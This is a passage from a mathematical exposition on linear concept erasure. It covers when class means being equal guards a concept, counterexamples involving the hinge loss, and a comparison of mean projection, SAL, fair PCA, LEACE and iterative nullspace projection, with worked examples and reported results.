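$$0.45\,h(u) + 0.45\,h(v) + 0.2 - 0.025\,h(u) - 0.075\,h(v) = 0.2 + 0.425\,h(u) + 0.375\,h(v),$$

which is never below 0.2. Equality requires $u=v=1$, so the constant score 1 is the only optimum.

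The gradient argument fails here because the hinge loss has a corner at $s=1$, which is also the best constant score. Under a smooth loss, a slight tilt raises the loss at one of the two points of class 1 and lowers it at the other. These changes cancel to first order, leaving only the reduction in loss on class 0. At the corner they do not cancel, because raising one point's score does not reduce its loss, while lowering the other's score increases its loss to first order.

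Rifkin, Pontil and Verri (1999), in *A Note on Support Vector Machine Degeneracy*, derived the exact condition for this to happen on a finite dataset. They call a support vector machine degenerate if its optimal weights are zero, so that it classifies all future examples alike. Let the smaller class have $n$ points. The machine is degenerate if and only if one can give each point of the larger class a weight between 0 and 1, such that the weights sum to $n$ and the weighted sum of these points equals the sum of the points in the smaller class. The condition does not depend on the strength of the penalty on large values of the machine's weights. With 20 examples in the proportions above, there are nine points at $-1$, nine at $+1$ and two at $0.5$. Weights of $1/18$ on each point at $-1$ and $1/6$ on each point at $+1$ sum to 2. The weighted sum of these points is 1, as is the sum of the two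 points at $0.5$, so the machine is degenerate.

If the classes are equally large, every weight must be 1. The two sums are then equal, and so are the means. On balanced data, the hinge loss is therefore as good a test of equal means as cross-entropy.

Rifkin and colleagues considered the condition so stringent that one should never expect to meet it in practice. This seems right for balanced classes, whose means rarely coincide exactly unless someone has made them equal, but less convincing for unbalanced ones. In the example, class 0 could lie anywhere between $-1$ and $+1$ and the best hinge predictor would still be constant. High dimension makes degeneracy less likely, because it requires the mean of the smaller class to lie in the convex hull of the larger one (the set of all weighted averages of its points). Still, zero weights from a support vector machine trained on unbalanced data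 do not imply that the class means are equal, whereas zero weights from an unpenalised logistic regression do.

### How much a difference in means is worth

The theorem says only whether a gain exists. Under the squared loss, the size of the gain has a closed form. Let $X$ have finite variance and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XX}$, and treat a binary $Z$ as a number, 0 or 1. The least-squares predictor of $Z$ has the weights

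$$w = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z) = p(1-p)\,\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta,$$

and it lowers the mean squared error by $\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)$, which is $p^2(1-p)^2\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta$. The best constant predictor has an error of $p(1-p)$, the variance of $Z$. Dividing the reduction by this error gives the share of the variance explained, known in regression as $R^2$:

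$$R^2 = p(1-p)\;\delta^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta.$$

It is zero only if $\delta = 0$, so for data with finite variance the squared loss gives a second proof of necessity. If some coordinates are redundant, $\Sigma_{XX}$ has no inverse, but the proof still works with a pseudoinverse. This is because any combination of coordinates that never varies has zero covariance with $Z$, as He and colleagues show in an appendix, so the class means cannot differ along it.

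In the hinge example, the variance of $x$ is 0.9225, so $R^2 = 0.09 \times 0.25 / 0.9225$, or about 2.4%. The three losses compare as follows on that dataset.

| Loss | Best constant predictor | Best linear predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.325 | 0.312 |
| Squared (one-hot labels) | 0.180 | 0.176 |
| Hinge | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The length of $\delta$ says little by itself, because the formula measures $\delta$ against the spread of the data. Let $\Sigma_{\mathrm{w}}$ be the average covariance matrix within the classes, and let $D^2 = \delta^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathrm{w}}^{-1}\delta$. Then $D$, the Mahalanobis distance, is the gap between the class means in within-class standard deviations, along the direction in which this gap is widest. Since $\Sigma_{XX} = \Sigma_{\mathrm{w}} + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^{\top}$, the share of variance explained becomes

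$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)D^2}{1 + p(1-p)D^2}.$$

| Gap $D$ | $R^2$, 50/50 split | $R^2$, 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 26% |
| 3 | 69% | 45% |

The best weights point along $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta$, which in general is not the direction of $\delta$. In the four-point dataset in the plane, $\delta = (0,2)$ and $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta = (-2,2)$. This is the direction of the score $x_2 - x_1$, which separated the classes perfectly, and $R^2$ is 1. A predictor that uses only the second coordinate, the direction of $\delta$, explains half the variance. The first coordinate alone cannot predict the label, but subtracting it removes variation that the two coordinates share.

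Linear discriminant analysis gives the same direction, because $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{w}}$ differ only by a multiple of $\delta\delta^{\top}$, so $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta$ and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{w}}^{-1}\delta$ are parallel. *Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) notes that neither the class proportions nor the numbers that code the classes affect the regression's direction.

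For small mean differences, the gain under cross-entropy is about $R^2/2$. Near the best constant predictor, the expected cross-entropy is roughly quadratic in the weights, with slope $-p(1-p)\delta$ at that predictor and, with the bias optimised for each choice of weights, curvature $p(1-p)\Sigma_{XX}$. The minimum of this quadratic is $R^2/2$ below the constant predictor's loss. In the example, $R^2/2$ is 0.0122 and the actual gain is 0.0129. This gain is the V-information in the earlier, graded definition of guardedness, so a mean difference that explains 2% of the variance corresponds to a V-information of about 0.01.

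### Which directions can beat the constant predictor

A small step in any direction that has a positive inner product with $\delta$ lowers the cross-entropy, since the gradient is a negative multiple of $\delta$. Two theorems in the post by EleutherAI extend this to other losses on a single score $\beta^{\top}x + \alpha$. The loss must be convex. It must also be monotonic, meaning that as the score increases, the loss never rises on class 1 and never falls on class 0. The hinge loss meets both conditions. The post calls a predictor *admissible* if its expected loss is strictly below the trivially attainable loss.

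By the first theorem, every admissible predictor has $\beta^{\top}\delta > 0$. Suppose instead that $\beta^{\top}\delta \le 0$. Then the average score of class 1 is no higher than that of class 0, and the overall average $m$ lies between them. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each example's score with its class average does not increase the loss. Raising the class 1 average to $m$ and lowering the class 0 average to $m$ does not increase it either, because the loss is monotonic. Every example then has the score $m$, so the original loss was at least that of a constant predictor.

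The squared loss is not monotonic, since with labels 0 and 1 it penalises a score of 3 on class 1 more than a score of 1. The conclusion holds for it all the same. The expected squared error of a score $s$ is at least

$$\operatorname{Var}(s - Z) = \operatorname{Var}(s) + \operatorname{Var}(Z) - 2p(1-p)\,\beta^{\top}\delta,$$

and if $\beta^{\top}\delta \le 0$, this is no less than $\operatorname{Var}(Z)$, the error of the best constant.

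According to the second theorem, the converse, for every convex monotonic loss and any $\beta$ with $\beta^{\top}\delta > 0$, some $c > 0$ and $\alpha$ make $c\beta^{\top}x + \alpha$ admissible, meaning that it does better than the best constant. The hinge example shows that this is false as stated. In that example $\delta = -0.5$, so $\beta = -1$ gives a positive inner product of 0.5, but no linear predictor has an expected hinge loss below 0.2, which the constant score 1 attains.

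The proof in EleutherAI's post goes wrong in its treatment of the derivative at the best constant score $\alpha$. With respect to the scale $c$, at $c=0$, the derivative of the expected loss is

$$p\,\mathcal{L}'(\alpha, 1)\;\beta^{\top}\delta,$$

where $\mathcal{L}'(\alpha,1)$ is the slope of the loss on class 1. The proof sets this product to zero and concludes that $\beta^{\top}\delta$ is zero, which is valid only if the loss has a slope at $\alpha$ on both classes and the slope on class 1 is not zero. Under the hinge loss with a 90/10 split, the best constant score is at the corner of the loss on the common class, where no slope exists.

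Requiring the loss to be differentiable is not enough to make the theorem hold. The loss $\max(0,-\eta)^2$ on class 1 and $\max(0,\eta)^2$ on class 0 is convex, monotonic and differentiable. But the constant score 0 has zero loss on both classes, so no predictor can improve on it, even when the class means differ.

The converse holds on any finite dataset if a best constant score exists, the loss is differentiable at that score for both classes, and its slope on class 1 is not zero. Monotonicity then makes that slope negative, so the derivative above is negative whenever $\beta^{\top}\delta > 0$, and a small positive $c$ lowers the loss. Cross-entropy meets these conditions, with a slope of $p-1$ on class 1. The error does not affect the equivalence between guardedness and equal means, because that result needs only one suitable loss.

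EleutherAI used the two theorems to explain an experimental finding by Sam Marks and Max Tegmark, who had changed the behaviour of language models by adding multiples of $\delta$ to their internal vectors. Adding $au$ to a vector, where $u$ has unit length, changes a linear score by $a\beta^{\top}u$. Suppose we know only that the model's own score for the concept is linear and beats the best constant on the available labels. Under cross-entropy, $\beta$ could then point in any direction that has a positive inner product with $\delta$. A shift along $\delta$ is the only one that raises the score for every possible $\beta$, because for any other direction $u$, some possible $\beta$ have a negative inner product with $u$, and the edit would move the score the wrong way.

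## Zero covariance and the maps that equalise means in one step

An eraser has to collapse the directions in which the class means differ, because adding the same vector to every example moves all the means together and leaves their differences unchanged. The cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ determines both these directions and the full set of affine maps that guard $Z$.

### Covariance with a one-hot label

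Write $\mu$ for the overall mean of $X$, $\mu_j$ for the mean of class $j$ and $p_j$ for its probability. The covariance in the gradient of the cross-entropy came from the following identity, which holds because $XZ_j$ equals $X$ on class $j$ and zero elsewhere:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X, Z_j) = p_j\mu_j - p_j\mu = p_j(\mu_j - \mu).$$

This line is the whole proof of Theorem 3.4 in *LEACE*. Every $p_j$ is positive, so column $j$ of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is zero exactly when the mean of class $j$ equals the overall mean. The whole matrix is therefore zero exactly when all the class means are equal.

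The columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ sum to zero because the class indicators always sum to 1, so with $k$ classes the matrix has rank at most $k-1$. With two classes, both columns are multiples of the mean difference $\delta$, namely $p(1-p)\delta$ and $-p(1-p)\delta$, where $p$ is the probability of class 1.

When class means are equal, every linear score also has the same average in every class or, equivalently, zero correlation with every class indicator. This is the statistical parity of Theorem C.2. For example, if the vectors have the same mean for men and women, a linear score for suitability as a surgeon computed from them has the same average for both, even if its designer never considered gender.

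Equal average scores are a weaker condition than those usually used in the fairness literature. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, start from demographic parity, which requires a classifier's decisions to be independent of the group. They relax it twice, first by considering only linear functions of the data and then by requiring zero correlation instead of independence. They also show that the relaxation loses nothing if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix, because equal means then make the two distributions identical and no function, linear or nonlinear, can separate the groups. Without such an assumption, applying a threshold to scores with equal averages can still give unequal decisions.

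### Why numerical concepts keep only the squared loss

If $Z$ is a number such as age or income, zero covariance guards it under the squared loss but not under every convex loss.

Suppose $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If $X=0$, then $Z$ is always 1. If $X=1$, then $Z$ is 0 with probability $2/3$ and 3 with probability $1/3$. The average of $Z$ is 1 in both cases, so the covariance is zero and the best least-squares predictor is the constant 1. Under the absolute error $|\eta - z|$, which is also convex, the best constant is again 1, with an expected loss of $2/3$. But the linear predictor $1-x$ has an expected loss of $1/2$, because it predicts the median of $Z$ in each case.

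The derivative of the squared loss with respect to the score $\eta$ is $2(\eta - Z)$, which is linear in $Z$, so at the best constant predictor the gradient with respect to the weights depends only on $\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)$. The derivative of the absolute error is the sign of $\eta - Z$, and $X$ can be correlated with that sign while being uncorrelated with $Z$. This cannot happen with one-hot labels, because any function $f$ of the class equals $\sum_j f(j)Z_j$, a linear combination of the indicators. If $X$ is uncorrelated with the indicators, it is uncorrelated with every function of the class.

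If the three values of $Z$ in the example are treated as three classes, the class means of $X$ are 1, 0 and 1, so $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is not zero and an eraser would have something to remove. Dividing a numerical concept into brackets therefore gives a guarantee that covers more losses than using the number itself, but the guarantee applies only to the brackets, and the eraser removes more directions.

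### Which affine maps guard the concept

Apply an affine map $r(x) = Px + b$ to the data. Covariance ignores constants and is linear, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(PX + b,\, Z) = P\,\Sigma_{XZ}.$$

By Theorem 3.4, an affine map with matrix $P$ linearly guards $Z$ if and only if $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$, meaning that $P$ sends every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. This is Theorem 4.1 of *LEACE*. For two classes, the condition is $P\delta = 0$.

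The condition does not constrain the bias $b$ or what $P$ does to directions outside the span of the columns. For instance, the zero map satisfies it, although it destroys all the data. Any weighted sum of two matrices that satisfy the condition also satisfies it, because the condition is linear in $P$.

Shrinking the mean difference $\delta$ without making it zero does not stop a new linear classifier from using it. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) tried a partial eraser, $\lambda P + (1-\lambda)I$, for cases where nobody can retrain the classifier that reads the vectors. It sends $\delta$ to $(1-\lambda)\delta$, which is nonzero for every $\lambda$ below 1. A classifier with fixed weights may lose accuracy on gender as $\lambda$ grows, but a newly trained one can make up for the shrinkage with larger weights. Because using scaled-down data takes larger weights,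 Kleindessner and colleagues append a scaled-down copy of the original data to their fair representation and rely on a penalty on large weights to stop later models from using it. In *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that for normally distributed data, no invertible linear map reduces the separation between two groups relative to the spread of the edited data, however strongly it shrinks $\delta$.

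The rank of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the number of dimensions an eraser must remove. Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech labels from BERT, a language model. The number of classes can become a problem when the concept is a person's identity. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) applies LEACE to recordings of brain activity to remove each subject's identity. It skips cases where the number of subjects minus one reaches the dimension of the vectors, because the differences between the subjects' means can then span the entire space.

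The same study also notes that erasing identity erases any diagnosis that is constant for each subject. Such a diagnosis is a function of the class, and therefore a linear combination of the indicators, so its covariance with $X$ is a linear combination of the columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, all of which $P$ sends to zero. This happens under every affine eraser that guards identity. A label that varies within subjects, such as whether the eyes are open, can survive.

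When a numerical concept has many dimensions, zero covariance may require erasing all of $X$. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats a vector of expert features as the concept. In its worked case, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is square and invertible, so $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ forces $P = 0$. Some of the covariances are small, but the condition depends only on the span of the columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, so removing a weak correlation removes as many dimensions as removing a strong one.

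### Mean projection, spectral removal and fair PCA

The simplest eraser for two classes removes the component of each vector along $\delta$:

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}x}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\,\delta.$$

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, call this mean projection. They wanted a single projection to make the distributions of the two classes as similar as possible, and they chose the mean as a characteristic point of each distribution. Since $r(\delta) = 0$, Theorem 4.1 applies.

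For $n$ classes they use $n-1$ projections, and the order of calculation matters. Suppose three classes have means $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Projecting along the first difference, $(1,0)$, moves the means to $(0,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Projecting next along the original difference between the first and third means, $(1,1)$, moves the third mean to $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which still differs from the others. One has to either recompute that difference after the first projection, which gives $(0,1)$, or remove the whole span of the differences at once.

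Spectral attribute removal (SAL), the method of Shao and colleagues, removes the span in one step. It computes a singular value decomposition of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, which orders orthogonal directions in the space of $X$ by how strongly they covary with $Z$, and drops the first $n$. The directions with nonzero singular values form a basis of the column space, so SAL guards $Z$ if $n$ equals the rank of $\Sigma_{XZ}$. If $n$ is smaller, some covariance remains. Shao and colleagues choose $n$ from the ratio between the largest singular value and the first one they keep, and this can give an $n$ below the rank.

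In their experiment on gender in GloVe word vectors, removing one direction left a linear classifier's accuracy at 100%, and removing two brought it down to 50.2%. This is puzzling because with two classes the rank is 1, so removing one direction should suffice. If a hyperplane separates the classes perfectly, it also separates their means, so the means were still unequal after the first removal. The first direction therefore cannot have been $\delta$.

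A likely explanation is that the data were not centred. The derivation assumes that $X$ and $Z$ have mean zero, but the printed formula averages the products $xz^{\top}$ without subtracting the means. On uncentred data with one-hot labels, the columns of the matrix are $p_j\mu_j$ instead of $p_j(\mu_j - \mu)$. For two classes, they generally span a plane that contains both $\delta$ and the overall mean $\mu$. If $\mu$ is long, the first singular direction lies close to it, and removing $\delta$ completely also requires removing the second. This would also explain the reported results on short biographies encoded by BERT, where the gap between the sexes in how often professions were correctly recognised fell from 0.21 to 0.17 with one direction removed and to 0.09 with two.

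Fair PCA, the method of Kleindessner and colleagues, combines erasure with compression. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the subspace of a chosen dimension $m$ that best approximates the data. Fair PCA finds the best such subspace orthogonal to $\delta$, by building an orthonormal basis for the space orthogonal to $\delta$ and running ordinary PCA on the coordinates in that basis. For $k$ groups, the subspace must be orthogonal to every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, and the procedure works as long as $m$ is at most $d-k+1$. At the largest possible dimension for two groups, $m = d-1$, it keeps the same subspace as centred SAL, which is the same as mean projection.

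Kleindessner and colleagues tested the method on the Adult Income dataset, compressing 97 features to 10. A linear support vector machine predicting income had an accuracy of 82.7% after ordinary PCA and 81.3% after fair PCA. The violation of demographic parity fell from 0.18 to 0.04. The theorem does not guarantee zero violation, because it equalises the groups' average scores and not the decisions based on them.

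All three methods met the condition for linear guardedness before anyone had proved it was the right one. Belrose and colleagues say the earlier authors were "unable to prove this fact", which is fair, but the three cases differ. Kleindessner and colleagues came closest, proving that their constraint is the same as equal group means and that it leaves every linear score uncorrelated with the group, but they did not connect this to the loss of a trained classifier. Shao and colleagues argued from covariance and did not mention class means.

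Haghighatkhah and colleagues proved a guarantee for a variant that replaces each mean by a Tukey median, a point with as many of the class's examples as possible on every side of it. After that projection, any linear classifier makes at least $n/(d+1)$ errors on classes of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. With 7,500 words per class in 300 dimensions, that guarantees only 25 errors. They gave no such bound for mean projection, and warned that a few outliers can pull a mean so far that the classes remain easy to separate. The warning is correct for accuracy, as the skewed dataset with its rare points at $+9$ illustrates, but mean projection has a complete guarantee for convex losses.

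### Removing less from four points

Mean projection, SAL and fair PCA are orthogonal projections, which remove some directions and leave all perpendicular ones unchanged. Belrose and colleagues use the four-point dataset to show that an orthogonal projection is not necessarily the smallest possible edit, even though it moves each point to the nearest point of the subspace it keeps.

In that dataset, whose points the table below lists, $\delta = (0,2)$. A matrix $P$ guards the class if and only if it sends $(0,2)$ to zero, so its second column must be zero. It therefore turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(ax_1, cx_1)$ for some numbers $a$ and $c$. If we code the classes as $z=+1$ and $z=-1$, every point satisfies $x_2 = x_1 + z$, and $x_1$ is uncorrelated with $z$. The mean squared change is then

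$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(ax_1 - x_1)^2 + (cx_1 - x_1 - z)^2\bigr] = (a-1)^2 + (c-1)^2 + 1.$$

Removing the second coordinate orthogonally corresponds to $a=1$ and $c=0$ and gives an objective value of 2. The minimum is 1, at $a=c=1$, where the map replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first.

| Point | Class | After orthogonal removal | After the least-squares map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
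| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −2) | 0 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| **Mean squared change** | | **2** | **1** |

Both maps leave one point of each class at each of two locations, so even a nonlinear classifier fails here. But the second coordinate contained both the class and a copy of $x_1$. Orthogonal removal deletes both, whereas the better map restores the copy from the first coordinate. The better map is an *oblique* projection, meaning it moves points along $\delta$ onto a subspace that is not perpendicular to $\delta$. The condition $P\delta = 0$ determines which direction is removed, but not which subspace the points are moved onto.

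### LEACE

LEACE makes this choice in general. Assume that $X$ has finite variance and, for simplicity, an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XX}$ (otherwise pseudoinverses take the place of inverses). The formula is

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - \Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\,\Pi\,\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}(x - \mu),$$

where $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\Sigma_{XZ}$. Reading from the right, one subtracts the mean and multiplies by $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$. This step, known as whitening, gives the data unit variance in every direction and removes all correlation between coordinates. In the whitened space, $\Pi$ picks out the part that covaries with $Z$. Multiplying by $\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}$ returns this part to the original coordinates, and subtracting it from $x$ leaves the erased vector.

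To see why no affine guarding map makes a smaller edit, we split the whitened data into the part $T$ that $\Pi$ keeps and the remainder $R$, which is uncorrelated with $T$. $R$ is also uncorrelated with $Z$, but every nonzero linear combination of the components of $T$ within its subspace is correlated with at least one class indicator. Each centred coordinate of $X$ is a sum $\alpha^{\top}T + \gamma^{\top}R$ for some fixed vectors $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. A guarding map must replace this sum with something uncorrelated with $Z$, so it cannot use $T$. Because $T$ and $R$ are uncorrelated, the mean squared error is at least the variance of $\alpha^{\top}T$, and keeping exactly $\gamma^{\top}R$ attains this bound. Shifting the mean would only add to the error, so the formula leaves $\mu$ unchanged.

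The argument applies to each coordinate separately and works in any basis. LEACE therefore minimises the mean squared change in every norm that comes from an inner product, including the ordinary Euclidean norm and norms that weight some directions more heavily.

For two classes the formula simplifies to

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

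Like mean projection, LEACE moves each point only along $\delta$. The distance depends on the point's coordinate along $\delta$ in mean projection, and on $\delta^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x-\mu)$ in LEACE, which is the least-squares predictor of the class up to scale. On the four points, $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta = (-2,2)$ and the denominator is 4, so LEACE subtracts $x_2 - x_1$ from the second coordinate, which becomes $x_1$, as in the table.

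On centred data, the mean squared change that mean projection makes to $X$ is the variance of $X$ along $\delta$. For LEACE, it is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 / (\delta^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta)$. The two are equal if $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_{XX}$, for example when the data vary equally in all directions, and otherwise LEACE makes the smaller change.

This optimality holds for the covariance matrix used in the formula. Aimoldin and colleagues study a model in which the variation within each group is equal in all directions, so the eraser that changes the data least is an orthogonal projection. When fitted to a finite sample, mean projection, centred SAL and LEACE all delete the same estimated $\delta$. But LEACE also uses an estimated covariance matrix, whose random errors make its projection oblique, so its edit to new data can be larger than that of the other two.

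The edit can be even smaller if the true label is available whenever one applies the eraser. Belrose and colleagues derive this version as Oracle LEACE, which for a one-hot label subtracts each example's class mean and adds the overall mean. With two classes, the mean squared change is $p(1-p)\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. Since $R^2 = p(1-p)\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta$, the mean squared change under ordinary LEACE is $1/R^2$ times as large. On the four points, $R^2$ is 1 and the two versions coincide. For balanced classes whose means are one within-class standard deviation apart, $R^2$ is 20%, so the mean squared change is five times as large under ordinary LEACE.

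### When the choice of eraser matters

Mean projection and LEACE are interchangeable for a linear predictor trained from scratch on the erased vectors with no penalty on its weights. A linear score on either version of the data is a linear function of the original $x$ that does not change when $x$ moves along $\delta$, and every such function can be obtained from both versions. The best linear predictor of any other label is therefore the same for both.

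The choice of map matters when the model that takes the vectors as input has fixed weights. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) makes this point about projections that delete the same directions but land in different subspaces, and gives language models as the typical case because retraining their last layer is seldom feasible. The paper's method, SPLICE, selects where the points land to preserve information about a chosen task, whereas LEACE does so to keep the edit small.

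Belrose and colleagues measured the difference by erasing part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte without intervention, 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with full-rank SAL. A predictor that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.90. Deleting a random subspace of the same dimension left the loss at 0.69. Both erasers satisfy the same guarantee at each layer, so a researcher who used only SAL would have attributed much of the damage it does to other information to the model's reliance on part of speech.

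Oblique projections can lengthen vectors. On the four points, for example, LEACE moves $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. In some models, scrubbing with LEACE made the vectors grow at certain layers until the computation failed, which never happened with SAL. The remedy was to use a weighted average of the LEACE and SAL matrices whenever LEACE alone would increase the total variance. The average still guards $Z$, because the condition is linear in $P$. In exact arithmetic, LEACE cannot increase the variance on the data used for fitting, because the part it removes from each coordinate is uncorrelated with what remains. The growth therefore presumably came from rounding errors or from vectors unlike those data.

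### The same condition in affine steering

Researchers have since used the condition to change a model's behaviour as well as to hide concepts from it. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) looks for the smallest affine change that gives the vectors of one class, such as toxic text, the same mean as the other class, whose vectors it leaves unchanged. The solution is to add the difference between the two means, which justifies a shift that others had already used without a derivation. In GPT-2, this shift lowered the average toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations from 0.39 to 0.33, and matching the covariance matrices as well lowered it to 0.29. *MidSteer*, published in May 2026, shows that the common practice of projecting out a unit vector along $\delta$ is LEACE for data with mean zero and unit covariance. Subtracting twice what LEACE subtracts reverses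 the sign of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ instead of making it zero, and so swaps a concept with its absence. To turn one concept into another without also turning the second into the first, *MidSteer* finds the smallest affine map that makes the vectors' covariance with the first concept equal to their original covariance with the second. If the second concept never varies, that original covariance is zero and the map is LEACE. On Llama 2, switching from toxicity to helpfulness lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, compared with 0.346 for the two-way swap, although this took an edit five times as strong as the theorem prescribes.

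## Iterative nullspace projection seen through the theorem

Mean projection, SAL and LEACE use averages and covariances to calculate which directions to remove. An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), finds them by training classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in *Null It Out* in 2020, and it is still popular. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP but mention neither mean projection nor LEACE. *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?* (2026) applies both INLP and LEACE to image vectors that group by viewing condition when they should group by place. INLP makes a concept hard to predict linearly, but it usually removes many more directions than the theorem requires.

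### The algorithm

INLP begins with the original vectors and repeats two steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict $Z$ from the current vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights send to zero. For two classes and a weight vector $w$, this subtracts the component along $w$:

$$x \mapsto x - \frac{w^{\top}x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

Iterative nullspace projection stops when a newly trained classifier predicts $Z$ no better than always guessing the majority class, or after a fixed number of rounds. With $k$ classes, the classifier has up to $k$ independent weight vectors, and each round removes all of their directions from the representation.

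After a projection, the old classifier gives every example the same score, but a new one may still predict $Z$ from another direction. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, for a binary concept and a convex loss, a classifier trained by gradient descent from zero weights is orthogonal to all earlier ones. This is because each gradient step adds a multiple of some input vector to the weights, and the projected inputs have no component along the earlier directions. Later projections therefore never undo earlier ones, and $n$ rounds remove $n$ dimensions.

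This orthogonality is also why Ravfogel and colleagues believed that a concept occupies many directions. Earlier work had removed gender from word vectors by deleting a few hand-picked differences, such as the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". When they deleted ten such differences from GloVe vectors, a linear classifier still recovered gender with 80.7% accuracy. After ten rounds of INLP, accuracy was 54.4%. Each new classifier used a direction at right angles to all the previous ones and still did better than chance, so they concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

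Each direction the classifiers found does predict the concept, but it may do so only through its correlation with other directions, in which case it doesn't have to be removed separately. For a binary concept, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ has rank 1, so an affine eraser needs to remove only one dimension.

### The wrong direction

Under the squared loss, the best classifier's weights are proportional to $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta$, whereas the direction to remove is $\delta$. (For more classes, replace $\delta$ by the columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$.) Projecting along $w = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta$ leaves the mean difference

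$$\delta - \frac{w^{\top}\delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

which is zero only if $w$ and $\delta$ are parallel. That requires $\Sigma_{XX}\delta = \lambda\delta$ for some number $\lambda$, so one round is enough only when $\delta$ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

In the four-point dataset, $\delta = (0,2)$, but least squares and a support vector machine both give weights along $(-1,1)$. The first projection moves class 1 to $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(-0.5,-0.5)$, and class 0 to $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(-1.5,-1.5)$. The means still differ by $(1,1)$. All the points now lie on one line through the origin, so the second round removes that direction and sends every point to the origin.

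| Eraser | Dimensions removed | Class means equal? | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | 1 | No | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | 2 | Yes | 3 |
| Mean projection | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| LEACE | 1 | Yes | 1 |

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), several of whom had developed INLP, proved in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that INLP can remove more directions than necessary. They observed that the best regression weights and the covariance between input and target generally point in different directions. They also abandoned the idea that erasing gender requires removing many directions, after finding single directions whose removal was enough.

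For the squared loss one can work out how many rounds INLP needs. Assume that $\Sigma_{XX}$ is invertible, and let $w_1, w_2, \dots$ be the successive weight vectors. Each solves a least-squares problem within the dimensions that remain, so $\Sigma_{XX}w_{n+1}$ is a multiple of $\delta$ plus some combination of $w_1,\dots,w_n$. Multiplying by $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}$ shows, by induction, that the first $n$ weight vectors span the same space as

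$$\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta,\ \ \Sigma_{XX}^{-2}\delta,\ \dots,\ \Sigma_{XX}^{-n}\delta.$$

The class means become equal when this space contains $\delta$. That takes one round for each distinct eigenvalue of $\Sigma_{XX}$ whose eigenvectors contribute to $\delta$. In real data, the eigenvalues normally all differ and $\delta$ has some component along every eigenvector. Exact equality then takes $d$ rounds, which remove all of the data.

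Users stop long before that, with a small part of $\delta$ still in place. How quickly this remainder shrinks depends on the ratio of the data's largest variance along any direction to its smallest. By a standard bound on polynomial approximation, reducing $\delta$ to 1% of its length takes at most 27 rounds if the ratio is 100 and at most 265 if it is 10,000, and some datasets need that many. INLP can therefore run for dozens or hundreds of rounds on a concept for which removing one direction would have been enough. Penalizing large weights helps because it turns the weights towards $\delta$. As the penalty grows to infinity, INLP becomes mean projection.

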